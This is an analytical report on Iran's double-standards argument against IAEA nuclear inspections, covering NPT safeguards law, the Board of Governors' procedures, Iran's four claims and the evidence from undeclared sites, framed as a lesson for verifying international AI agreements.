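# Iran's double-standards argument against nuclear inspections, and what it means for verifying AI agreements

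## What Iran has agreed to, and who decides whether it complies

In its double-standards argument, the Iranian government objects that demands for nuclear inspections beyond what Iran has consented to violate its sovereignty, and that they are unfair while Israel, which has an unacknowledged nuclear arsenal, faces no similar demands. The dispute began in 2002, when an exile group revealed nuclear sites that Iran had not declared, and has continued through UN sanctions, a nuclear deal, the deal's collapse and two wars. In the quarter to November 2026, international inspectors visited only one Iranian site, the Bushehr power plant (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, Reuters). A state suspected of breaking an AI agreement could raise much the same objections to inspections.

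Much of the argument depends on what Iran has agreed to, which is set out in the treaties.

### The treaty and its two classes of member

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its members into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. The text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. They promise not to pass on nuclear weapons or help others make them, and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. Iran ratified the treaty in 1970 as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

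Only the non-nuclear-weapon states have to let inspectors in. Under Article III, each of them must conclude an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, or the Agency) and accept its safeguards, meaning the accounting, inspection and monitoring by which the Agency checks that nuclear material does not go into weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states have voluntarily opened some civilian plants to inspectors, and they choose which ones. Iran accepted this unequal treatment when it joined the treaty, so an Iranian complaint about discrimination has to rest on more than the treaty's own terms.

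Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives Iran's double-standards argument some support. It protects an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", provided that they keep to the treaty's bans on spreading and acquiring nuclear weapons. The article does not mention uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 to make reactor fuel at low levels and bomb material at high ones. Iran interprets Article IV as including a right to enrich, an interpretation the United States has long rejected.

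Article X allows a member to withdraw from the treaty if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have put its supreme interests in jeopardy. The member must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council and state what the events are, but it alone decides whether they justify withdrawal. Iran has threatened to withdraw but has never done so. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September 2025 that Iran would stay in the treaty even though UN sanctions were about to return (Davenport 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*).

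India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All four have nuclear weapons. The treaty recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, which all tested a weapon before 1967. Adding a sixth would require an amendment that all five approve, so in practice any of the four would have to give up its weapons to join. The treaty still affects non-members indirectly, because Article III forbids members to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to any non-nuclear-weapon state, whether or not it has joined, unless safeguards cover the material concerned.

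### Four layers of access

How much inspectors can see depends on which arrangements a state has accepted. Four matter here.

| Layer | What it opens to inspectors | When it applied to Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Item-specific safeguards | Only the facilities or material that an agreement names | Before 1974 |
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement | All nuclear material in peaceful use | Since 15 May 1974 |
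| Modified Code 3.1 | The design of a new plant, from the decision to build it | Iran accepted it in February 2003, renounced it in March 2007, resumed it in January 2016 and stopped in February 2021; the Agency regards it as binding throughout |
| Additional Protocol | Wider information, and access at short notice to undeclared places | Iran applied it without ratifying it from December 2003 to February 2006, and from January 2016 to February 2021 |

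Under item-specific safeguards, the oldest kind, the Agency can verify only the items named in the agreement. Nuclear Engineering International lists India, Israel and Pakistan as the states that have them. In Israel, inspectors visit the small Soreq research reactor but not the Dimona complex, where outside analysts believe Israel made the plutonium for its weapons.

In its comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), known as INFCIRC/214, Iran accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on its territory or under its control anywhere. Iran keeps accounts of the material, and the IAEA checks them with its own measurements, seals and cameras. If an unusual incident leads Iran to believe that material may have gone missing, it must send the IAEA a special report without delay.

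The same agreement also protects Iran. Iran can reject individual inspectors and send officials to accompany the rest. The Agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and must protect industrial secrets. On routine visits, inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities. The Agency usually gives a day's or a week's notice, but may make some visits unannounced. The agreement does not cover uranium mines.

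Iran's agreement even caps inspectors' time. For a plant that handles plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5%, the yearly maximum is 30 × √E inspector-days or 450, whichever is greater. E is the larger of the plant's stock and its annual throughput, measured in "effective kilograms". For enriched uranium, this is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment. Davenport gives Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium before the June 2025 war as 441 kilograms. If one plant had held all of it, E would have been 441 × 0.6², or about 159. The formula would have given about 378 days, so the maximum would have been 450. The Agency's standard agreement for non-nuclear-weapon states contains the same formula. The ceiling rises with the material a state holds. Within that limit, the Agency may consider factors such as how good the state's bookkeeping is.

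#### Early notice of new plants

Technical "subsidiary arrangements", rather than Iran's agreement itself, set the deadline for handing over the design of a new facility. The original version of the relevant clause, 3.1, required the design 180 days before nuclear material entered the plant, when the plant might be nearly finished. The Agency's governing body tightened the rule in 1992, after inspectors had missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq. Under the modified version, a state must report a plant as soon as it decides to build it.

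Whether the modified code still binds Iran is one of the few purely legal disputes in this case. Iran told the Agency in 2007 that it was going back to the old clause, and the Agency replied that Iran could not do so alone. The Agency has the better case, since Article 39 of INFCIRC/214 provides for changes to the subsidiary arrangements "by agreement" between the two sides. In June 2026 the Agency's Board of Governors took the same position in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), calling the modified code a legal obligation and stressing that Iran could not amend or suspend its safeguards agreement unilaterally.

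Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing that day. Seventeen months later, the Agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). If Iran had notified the Agency when it decided to build the plant, the Agency would have had the location on file well before the war.

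#### The Additional Protocol

Comprehensive safeguards work well on material that a state declares but poorly on material that it hides. The Agency learned this from Iraq, and NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, also cites South Africa and North Korea. The Agency responded with the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that states may accept or decline. A state that accepts it reports on its uranium mines and on activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuges. Inspectors can ask to visit other places, normally with 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces for traces of uranium. The state may insist on managed access, which limits the inspection to protect secrets unrelated to the inspectors' question.

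If a state has not adopted the Additional Protocol, the International Atomic Energy Agency can conclude only that the state's declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. If the state has adopted it, the Agency can, after a long evaluation, conclude that all nuclear material in the country stayed in peaceful use, which it calls the "broader conclusion". The Security Council included the broader conclusion in the timetable of Resolution 2231 on Iran (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026), but the Agency never reached it.

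Other states also lack a protocol in force. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* reports that at the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force, and 47 had only the agreement. Iran signed the protocol in December 2003 and acted as though it were in force, then stopped in February 2006, days after the Board voted to report it to the Security Council.

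Iran applied the protocol a second time under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Iran accepted limits on its enrichment and wider inspections, and the other parties lifted sanctions in return. The National Iranian American Council (NIAC) recounts that the United States left in May 2018, while the Agency was still confirming that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later and stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. Iran calls this a lawful response to the American exit, while the European governments call it a breach of the deal. Either way, Iran's 1974 agreement stayed in force, so it still had to account for all nuclear material.

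#### Special inspections

The Agency can seek access to undeclared places without the protocol, but the process is slow. Under Article 73 of INFCIRC/214, it may make a special inspection if it considers Iran's information and explanations, together with the results of routine visits, inadequate for it to do its job. It must promptly consult Iran before inspecting, and it needs Iran's agreement to see locations beyond the usual ones. If Iran refuses, the dispute can go to the Board or to a three-member arbitral tribunal.

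If the Board decides that an action by Iran is "essential and urgent" to verify that material has not gone to weapons, Article 18 lets it call on Iran to act without delay, regardless of any arbitration. The June 2026 resolution uses those words to demand full information on Iran's nuclear material and all the access needed to check it. But the Board cannot force Iran to admit inspectors. If Iran still refuses, the Board can find it in breach and report it to the Security Council.

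#### Obligations without consent

The Security Council has also imposed duties that do not depend on Iran's agreement. Using powers that bind every UN member, it ordered Iran to suspend enrichment between 2006 and 2010, and in 2010 to apply modified Code 3.1. Resolution 2231 lifted those orders as part of the JCPOA but included a "snapback", a procedure for restoring them that no veto could block. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used it in 2025, but Iran, Russia and China deny that the restoration was valid. If it was valid, whether Iran could drop the modified code in 2007 matters much less, because the Council has separately required Iran to apply it.

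### How the Board finds a breach

The Agency's inspectors gather the facts, and the governments on its Board of Governors decide whether a state has complied. Under Article XII.C of the Agency's founding Statute, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, currently Rafael Grossi, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy any non-compliance it finds, and "shall report" it to all Agency members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. If the state does not remedy it within a reasonable time, the Board may also cut off Agency assistance.

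The word "shall" is disputed. VCDNP (2022), a Vienna research centre on disarmament, treats the report as compulsory once the Board has made a finding. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States (the Quad) took the same view in their speech introducing the September 2026 resolution (UK Government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). The EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, described the report as a procedural step that the Statute requires. That reading fits the text, but the Statute sets no deadline. By the Quad's own account, the Board repeatedly delayed its report after its June 2025 finding to give Iran time to change course, so the timing was a political choice even if the duty to report is a legal one.

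Article 19 of INFCIRC/214 gives the Board another way to act, with a lower threshold. The Board does not have to show that Iran diverted anything. If it finds that the Agency "is not able to verify" that there was no diversion, it *may* report to the Security Council. It must first consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give Iran every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. A state that keeps inspectors out therefore cannot easily defend itself by saying that nobody has proved diversion. Article 22 sends other disputes to binding arbitration but exempts findings under Article 19, so Iran cannot appeal those findings to the tribunal.

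This gives the Board's membership some importance. The Board has 35 members. The outgoing Board designates 13 of them for leading the world or their region in nuclear technology, and the Agency's yearly General Conference of all members elects the other 22 with regional balance in mind. A state doesn't have to belong to the NPT to hold a seat. India, which never joined the treaty, has regularly served on the Board and judged treaty members' compliance.

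The Board can find a state in non-compliance by a simple majority of those voting. The Statute requires two thirds only for the budget and any matters the Board adds. IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* adds a few, such as appointing the Director General and reopening a recent decision, but not findings of non-compliance. FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, instead puts the threshold for a resolution at two thirds of the 35 members. That would be 24 votes, but the brief reports that the September 2026 resolution passed with 23.

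The rules also count a governor who abstains as not voting, so an abstention does nothing to stop a resolution. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, a resolution on Iran passed in November 2025 with 19 votes to three and 12 abstentions. It needed only 12 of the 22 votes cast. The rules set two thirds of the Board as the quorum, the number of governors who must attend, and the brief may have confused this with the number of votes needed to pass a resolution.

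Many of the governments that abstain belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing states. It grew out of a 1961 conference in Belgrade of countries that did not want to join either Cold War bloc. Iran joined in 1979 and chaired the movement from 2012 to 2016. India, Pakistan and North Korea are also members, but Israel is not. The movement has no treaty and cannot bind its members. Members in Vienna agree on joint statements, which one of them reads out at the Board and the General Conference, but each government decides its own vote. Members may therefore support Iran on some principle in a joint statement and then vote in different ways.

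A report to the Security Council does not impose any measures by itself. New sanctions would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto. Russia and China both hold vetoes and voted against the September 2026 report.

### Timeline

- **August 2002 to 2003:** An exile opposition group reveals sites at Natanz and Arak, and Agency inspectors go on to find nuclear work that Iran had not declared.
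- **September 2005:** The Board finds Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement.
- **February 2006:** The Board votes to report Iran to the Security Council, which imposes its first sanctions that December.
- **July 2015:** Iran and six powers conclude the JCPOA.
- **May 2018:** The United States leaves the JCPOA and restores its own sanctions.
- **12 June 2025:** The Board again finds Iran in non-compliance, over its failure to cooperate on undeclared material and sites.
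- **13 to 24 June 2025:** Israel attacks Iran and bombs nuclear facilities, and the United States strikes three of them on 22 June, by the dates in a report from the IAEA (2026).
- **28 September 2025:** UN sanctions return through snapback.
- **28 February 2026:** A second war begins, in which strikes again hit nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).
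- **9 September 2026:** The Board votes to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

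## Iran's argument in its own terms

The day after the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, Iran's first vice president, Mohammad Reza Aref, called the decision "the epitome of double standards", according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. He said that those who threaten Iran's infrastructure and civilisation had "no standing to judge". Aref was objecting to the judges, and his objection could be fair even if Iran had a clear duty to admit inspectors and could easily do so.

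Other Iranian officials dispute the duty itself, or say that Iran cannot carry it out. The phrase "double standards" covers all of these positions, so the argument is hard to answer as a whole. It combines four claims, about Iran's sovereignty, Israel's absence from the NPT, Iran's treatment compared with other NPT members, and the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites. Officials seldom lay out the full reasoning, but their statements contain the premises.

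### The sovereignty claim

1. A state owes inspectors only the access it has agreed to give.
2. Iran agreed to the 1974 safeguards agreement. Everything it accepted beyond that, including the Additional Protocol, was voluntary, and a state may take back a voluntary step.
3. The Board and the Quad demand access beyond the 1974 agreement.
4. Iran may therefore refuse that access without breaking any obligation.

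This part of Iran's argument disputes the legal duty to admit inspectors. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the UN bodies in Vienna, addressed the IAEA Board of Governors on 10 June 2026. He said that over nearly 25 years Iran had carried out many confidence-building measures and some commitments that went well beyond both its safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol (Najafi, 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA Board of Governer*). On this account, Iran broke no rule when it stopped applying the protocol in 2021, because it was withdrawing a concession.

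The third premise is true of only some of the Board's demands. In its September 2026 resolution, the Board asked for "prompt and unhindered access to all requested locations", as Rudaw quotes it, which is more than the 1974 agreement allows on routine visits. But the Board also wants an account of Iran's 60% enriched uranium, which the agreement plainly covers.

Iran's parliament used the word "sovereignty" in another sense. In June 2025 it passed a law obliging the government to suspend all cooperation with the Agency. The stated reason, as quoted in Rediff's *Iran approves law to suspend cooperation with atomic body* (2025), was that Israel and the United States had violated Iran's sovereignty and territorial integrity. The violation here is the bombing, but the law restricts the inspectors. Iran Daily, a state-owned newspaper, reports that the suspension lasts until Tehran is sure of respect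 for its sovereignty, the safety of its nuclear sites and scientists, and its rights under Article IV of the NPT, especially enrichment.

The law also bans more than an argument from consent can justify. It prohibits new surveillance cameras, access for inspectors and reporting to the Agency, according to *Iran Begins Nuclear Standoff by Suspending Cooperation with IAEA*, an analysis from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. Iran accepted inspections and reporting in 1974, so it cannot refuse them by arguing that it never agreed to them.

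### The non-party claim

1. The NPT's members have called on every state in the Middle East to join the treaty and accept comprehensive safeguards.
2. Israel has nuclear weapons and has not joined, and the United States shields it from pressure to do so.
3. An agency or government that presses Iran and keeps quiet about Israel is not impartial.
4. It therefore lacks the standing to demand more of Iran.

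This claim concerns the legitimacy of those who demand access. Iran stated it most fully in November 2026, in an exchange with Grossi, the Agency's head. Grossi told reporters that he applied no double standard, because Israel is not a party to the NPT. He said there would be a double standard if Israel were a party and he treated the two countries differently. Esmaeil Baqaei, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, replied in a post on 18 November that Grossi's answer "confuses formal legal status with institutional responsibility". *Irán cuestiona a Grossi* (2026), from Iran's Spanish-language state channel HispanTV, reproduces the opening of the post.

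Europa Press' *Teherán rechaza los argumentos del director del OIEA* (2026) reports Baqaei's further argument that if Iran is held to account because it belongs to the NPT, Israel's absence from the treaty should not permanently protect it from demands that it join. He cited a resolution that the NPT's members adopted in 1995, at the conference that extended the treaty indefinitely. It called on all states in the Middle East to join and to put all their facilities under comprehensive safeguards. HispanTV notes that the United States, Russia and Britain backed it. Baqaei also recalled that the treaty's 2000 review conference had mentioned Israel by name. His complaint is thus partly that the great powers made these demands of Israel and then stopped pursuing them.

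Baqaei did not deny that Israel is outside the treaty, or say that its absence released Iran from any obligation. *Iran Rejects Missile Negotiations, Says Contacts With IAEA Continue*, from the Iranian news agency IMNA, reports that on another occasion he accepted that Iran's legal obligations hold for as long as it remains in the NPT. The non-party claim is strongest when limited to a demand that the Agency and its leading members press Israel as well. It supports a grievance about fairness much better than it justifies keeping inspectors out.

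Iranian officials often make the claim more bluntly. Ynet News' *Iran against IAEA head* quotes Baqaei telling Grossi that he had made the Agency a "convenient tool" for states outside the NPT to deny members their basic rights. The underlying complaint is about incentives, since Iran joined the treaty, accepted inspections and was still attacked, while Israel stayed out and kept its arsenal. Press TV's *Disarmament without dealing with Israel's nukes is meaningless* (2026), from Iranian state television, reports that Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, extended the point to disarmament in general in September 2026, calling it futile while governments ignore Israel's weapons.

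Iran was more careful in a formal statement of March 2026, held by UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. Iran blamed American protection of Israel for undermining the credibility of the non-proliferation system. It also called Israel's accession to the NPT an essential prerequisite for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, but did not make it a condition for inspections of Iran's own sites.

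### The selective-treatment claim

1. The Agency should judge all comparable NPT members by the same technical standard.
2. Iran has accepted more inspection than any of them, and the Agency has never reported that it diverted nuclear material.
3. The Board has nevertheless found Iran in non-compliance, and has gone back to questions that it closed in 2015.
4. The findings therefore reflect the politics of the states that sponsored them, and Iran owes them no deference.

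This claim compares Iran with other members, not with Israel. To support the second premise, Najafi in June cited the Agency's own figures, according to which Iran accounted for more than 72% of the Agency's verification work in states that have comprehensive safeguards but no Additional Protocol. He also said, as Iranian officials constantly do, that inspectors have never reported the diversion of "even one gram".

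Najafi built a legal argument on that line in his next major speech, on 9 September. Najafi (2026) argued in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that a finding of non-compliance under the Agency's Statute requires "credible and verifiable evidence of a safeguards breach", and that Grossi never said in his report that the Agency had verified any diversion. This shifts the attack from the Board's motives to its legal powers. It also treats diversion as the only breach that counts, but a state can breach its agreement by failing to declare material or sites, and Article 19 lets the Board act without proof of diversion.

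Iran's argument about the 2015 file is stronger. That December, the Board ended its inquiry into Iran's suspected past weapons work, after the Agency had issued a "final assessment". Najafi accused the Quad of "selective amnesia" for leaving this out of its draft resolution. Any state would want a closed case to stay closed. But the Board could not have settled in 2015 the questions raised by uranium particles that inspectors collected from the undeclared sites at Turquzabad and Varamin in 2019 and 2020.

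Najafi also compared the warnings about Iran's enriched uranium with the slides and vials that the Security Council saw before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison has force because the weapons described in that presentation did not exist. But the Agency's inspectors had measured Iran's 60% uranium, and Najafi did not deny that it existed.

Baqaei's best example of unequal treatment compares Grossi's responses to similar attacks on nuclear facilities. Grossi condemned the attacks on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russia holds in Ukraine. After the strikes on Iran, Baqaei said, Grossi stated only in general terms that nobody should attack nuclear facilities, and did not condemn those responsible. This comparison does not depend on anyone's view of Iran's compliance.

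### The attack claim

1. Nobody can reasonably require a state to do what it cannot do safely.
2. The United States and Israel bombed Iranian sites that were under safeguards, and may bomb them again.
3. Iran did not create this danger.
4. Iran therefore cannot open those sites for now, and the attackers are to blame for what inspectors no longer know.

Iran's argument about the attacks concerns whether it is able to comply with safeguards. At a special session of the Board on 5 June 2026, Iran's representative counted 17 waves of attacks on its safeguarded facilities in the two wars and said one strike hit a structure 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr (*Iran Statement at the Special Session of the IAEA Board of Governors*, 2026, published by Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna). The representative also recalled the Agency's response when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The Board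 strongly condemned Israel within days and recommended suspending its membership, and the General Conference cut off assistance to it. Iran wants the Board to at least condemn the recent attacks.

Baqaei has also objected that bombed sites may leak radioactive material and that the Agency has no protocol for inspecting them (*Tehran*, in the Saudi-owned newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat). Iran also worries about who would get the inspectors' findings. In a letter to the Agency in the autumn of 2026, it pointed to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that safeguards information must stay confidential (*Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, an Associated Press story carried by Naharnet). A state that expects further air strikes has an obvious reason to hide which buildings survived and where it has moved its uranium,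 which is also the information inspectors most need.

Najafi goes further and implicates the Board, whose members he told in June that each war had followed one of their resolutions. The first war began a day after the June 2025 vote, and the second began three months after the vote that November. This timing helps explain why Iran treats a Board resolution as a threat, though it does not prove that the votes caused the attacks.

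Iran's delegation said on 7 September 2026 that responsibility for nuclear safety "rests exclusively with each State" (*Iran Statement at IAEA BoG*, 2026, on the mission's website). The delegation was talking about nuclear safety in general. If the principle were applied to inspections, Iran alone would decide when a damaged site is safe to enter, and therefore whether it can comply. The attack claim would then become a version of the sovereignty claim.

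### How officials move between the claims

Najafi's speech of 9 September 2026 shows most clearly how Iran moves between claiming a right to suspend safeguards and denying that it has suspended them. He complained that Iran's critics ignored legal principles that allow a state to suspend safeguards. He cited two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main code on how treaties work, one on duties that have become impossible to perform and the other on circumstances that have fundamentally changed. Shortly afterwards he said that Iran "has neither stopped nor suspended its safeguards obligations" and was "simply unable to perform them".

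Read charitably, Najafi may have been arguing in the alternative, as lawyers often do, and meant that Iran had suspended nothing but that the law would have allowed it to. But Iran has had a statute suspending cooperation since July 2025, and its government has taken both positions from the start. President Pezeshkian enacted the statute on 2 July, and The Irish Times' *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister* (2025) reported the next day that Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi had affirmed Iran's commitment to the treaty.

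Najafi's June speech has a similar tension. He said inspectors could not visit bombed sites partly because there were no established procedures. He then said that Iran and the Agency had reached an understanding on such procedures in Cairo, but that the Board's November 2025 resolution had made it useless. Iran declared the understanding terminated that same month. The resolution did not change conditions at the sites, so by Najafi's own account, politics as well as danger was keeping inspectors away.

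On the day of the September vote, Baqaei said that what the Board called non-compliance resulted from the American and Israeli attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks may explain why information on Iran's uranium has been missing since June 2025, but they cannot explain the Board's finding of that month, which came before the bombing.

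These shifts matter because each claim calls for a different answer. If danger is the obstacle, a lasting ceasefire and agreed procedures should remove it. They would not make a biased Agency impartial, and even an impartial Agency would have no right to access that Iran had never granted. An official who moves between these claims can answer a solution to one by raising another.

### How the emphasis changed

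Between 2003 and 2006 Iran mainly stressed its right to enrich uranium and the voluntary nature of its concessions, rather than the attacks it has emphasised at other times. In a joint statement with the British, French and German foreign ministers in Tehran on 21 October 2003, Iran announced that it had decided "voluntarily" to suspend enrichment and would sign the Additional Protocol. The three ministers recognised Iran's right to peaceful nuclear energy and said that the protocol was not meant to undermine any state's sovereignty. Because Iran had called the suspension voluntary, it could later present its return to enrichment as the use of a right. Its tone had hardened by 17 September 2005, when President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad used a speech at the UN General Assembly to accuse powerful states of imposing "nuclear apartheid".

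From 2008 Iran's argument turned to the evidence against it. Inspectors asked about documents that seemed to describe work on a nuclear warhead. Much of this material had come from other governments' intelligence services. Iran called it forged and began to portray the Agency as a channel for its enemies. Fereydoun Abbasi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, made that accusation at the General Conference on 17 September 2012. He said that explosives had cut the power lines to the Fordow enrichment plant a month earlier, and that inspectors had asked for an unannounced visit the morning after the explosion. He suggested that "terrorists and saboteurs" might have infiltrated the Agency, but offered no evidence beyond the timing. Iran raised a similar suspicion in its 2026 letter about confidentiality.

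After the United States left the JCPOA, Iran could make the simpler argument that it had kept its side of the deal and the Americans had not. President Hassan Rouhani announced on 8 May 2019 that Iran would stop observing the deal's limits on its stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water, and gave the remaining parties 60 days to deliver the economic benefits they had promised. This argument from reciprocity weakens the standing of the United States and arguably frees Iran from commitments that existed only under the deal, but it doesn't change Iran's obligations under the 1974 safeguards agreement.

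Iran's complaint about the deal continues in the dispute over snapback. China, Iran and Russia told the Board on 9 September 2026 that Resolution 2231 had expired in October 2025 (*China Iran and Russia Joint Statement at IAEA BoG*, 2026, also from the Iranian mission).

Attacks on Iran became the main basis of its argument in June 2025, but it had previously made the same argument on Syria's behalf. In a separate *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), its delegation told the Board in September 2026 that for more than a decade it had called for condemnation of Israel's attacks on Syria. In *Tehran calls IAEA Board resolution a stain on its sponsors* (2025), issued by the mission, Baqaei said that the Board's November 2025 resolution lacked "even the smallest reference to the root cause", meaning the strikes on Iran.

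The titles of Iran's official statements give a rough idea of its priorities. The mission's list of *IAEA Statements* includes 15 dated between September 2025 and April 2026. Three of their titles concern attacks on nuclear sites, three concern the dispute over UN sanctions, and none mentions Israel's absence from the NPT. Titles reveal little about the content of the speeches, and the March statement shows that Iran was still raising the subject. But the non-party claim became prominent again in November 2026 largely because Baqaei was responding to Grossi.

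Iran's position on inspections hardened over the same period. In September 2025 Najafi said that Iran was ready to keep cooperating if others respected its security and rights, according to Eghtesad Online's *Iran Says Ready to Continue IAEA Cooperation If Its Rights Respected* (2025). A year later he called access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". On 29 November 2026 Mohammad Eslami, the present head of the atomic energy organisation, said that Iran would not allow inspections of its nuclear facilities while the Agency refused to condemn the attacks, according to *Iran Refuses IAEA Inspections Until Attacks on Nuclear Facilities Are Condemned* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Najafi had described access as something Iran could not provide, but Eslami's refusal was a choice, since a condemnation would not clear the rubble or prevent another attack.

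## The case for demanding access

The governments that demand access accept the first premise of Iran's sovereignty claim, that a state owes inspectors only what it has agreed to, but they argue that Iran has already agreed to the access they want. When the Quad introduced its November 2025 resolution, the British ambassador, Corinne Kitsell, told the Board that the resolution "requests no more than what Iran is already ...", the Arms Control Association reported.

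### What Iran signed

Grossi's June 2026 report to the IAEA Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*, lists 22 declared facilities and one smaller location covered by the 1974 agreement. Grossi wrote that Iran could not suspend the agreement "under any circumstances". The agreement lasts as long as Iran belongs to the NPT, so Iran could lawfully end it by leaving the treaty. While Iran remains a member, it continues to claim that the treaty gives it a right to enrich uranium, and the other members can fairly expect the inspections it promised.

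Iran says that modified Code 3.1, the rule on early notice of new plants, was a voluntary measure tied to the JCPOA, and that it lapsed when the other side broke the deal. In its February quarterly report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA replied that Iran accepted the code in 2003, twelve years before the JCPOA, and that the deal has no legal effect on Iran's safeguards obligations. It added that Iran was the only state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement and significant nuclear activities that did not apply the code. On this point, at least, the IAEA is asking Iran to do what comparable states already do.

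The argument that Iran consented to inspections sometimes favours Iran. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors. The Agency complained that this seriously harmed its work, but conceded that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it. Iran's consent also does not support the demand that it ratify the Additional Protocol, which the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) repeated in September of that year. That demand relies on the Security Council resolutions restored by snapback, and although these order Iran to stop enriching uranium, they only call on it to apply and ratify the protocol.

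### Evidence from four undeclared sites

Most of the evidence that Iran broke its safeguards agreement comes from four places it never declared. In 2018 Israeli agents took an archive of nuclear documents from a Tehran warehouse. The next year, after reviewing all the information it had, the Agency began asking Iran about possible undeclared material and activities. Iran maintains that it had no duty to let inspectors into these places and did so as a favour. But in 2019 and 2020 Iran was still applying the Additional Protocol, which provides for such visits.

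**Lavisan-Shian**, in Tehran, is the site with the least physical evidence. The IAEA believes that in 2003 people there drilled into a disc of natural uranium metal and used the flakes to make neutron sources, which start the chain reaction in a bomb. Iran levelled the site in late 2003 and early 2004. The clearance left inspectors nothing useful to sample when they first visited in June 2004, and Iran would not show them the rubble, according to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025). The three analysts favour a hard line on Iran, but their paper gives the fullest public summary of the Agency's findings.

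In *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran said that the city had taken the land for an expressway and that the Agency had closed the matter in 2004. The Agency told Iran in January 2022 that it no longer regarded the issue as outstanding, although it had not accepted Iran's account. It saw little prospect of learning more, because so much time had passed and Iran had cleared the site.

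The Agency believes that Iran ran a pilot plant at Varamin between 1999 and 2003 that processed uranium ore and, on a laboratory scale, made the uranium gas that centrifuges enrich. Iran demolished most of the buildings in 2004. The Agency formally asked to visit in January 2020, and Iran refused for seven months, agreeing only after the Board passed a resolution calling on it to cooperate. Samples taken that August contained particles of processed uranium of the kind such a plant would leave. Iran says that the plant extracted sodium sulphate, an industrial salt, and closed because it was unprofitable. Inspectors found no trace of sodium sulphate, but Iran replied that this did not prove there had been none.

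The Agency thinks that containers from Varamin eventually went to Turquzabad, a warehouse area in Tehran. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, named the site in a speech to the UN in September 2018. From early November, satellite images showed people scraping and landscaping the ground, but inspectors did not take samples until February 2019. They still found particles of processed natural uranium, as well as slightly depleted uranium and low-enriched uranium containing uranium-236, an isotope that forms in reactors. The work at Varamin cannot account for the enriched and depleted particles, so at least some of the contamination must have come from elsewhere.

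Iran describes Turquzabad as a storage site for detergents, food, tyres and scrap, and says a tenant altered the ground at the landlord's request. In June 2023 it told the Agency that it had "exhausted all its efforts" to find where the particles came from. Two years later it said its security services had found new signs of sabotage. Iran also says workers dismantled every container on the spot, while the Agency believes some left intact in 2018 for an unknown destination. In August 2023 Iran promised information on where the dismantled containers had gone, but it had not supplied any by February 2025.

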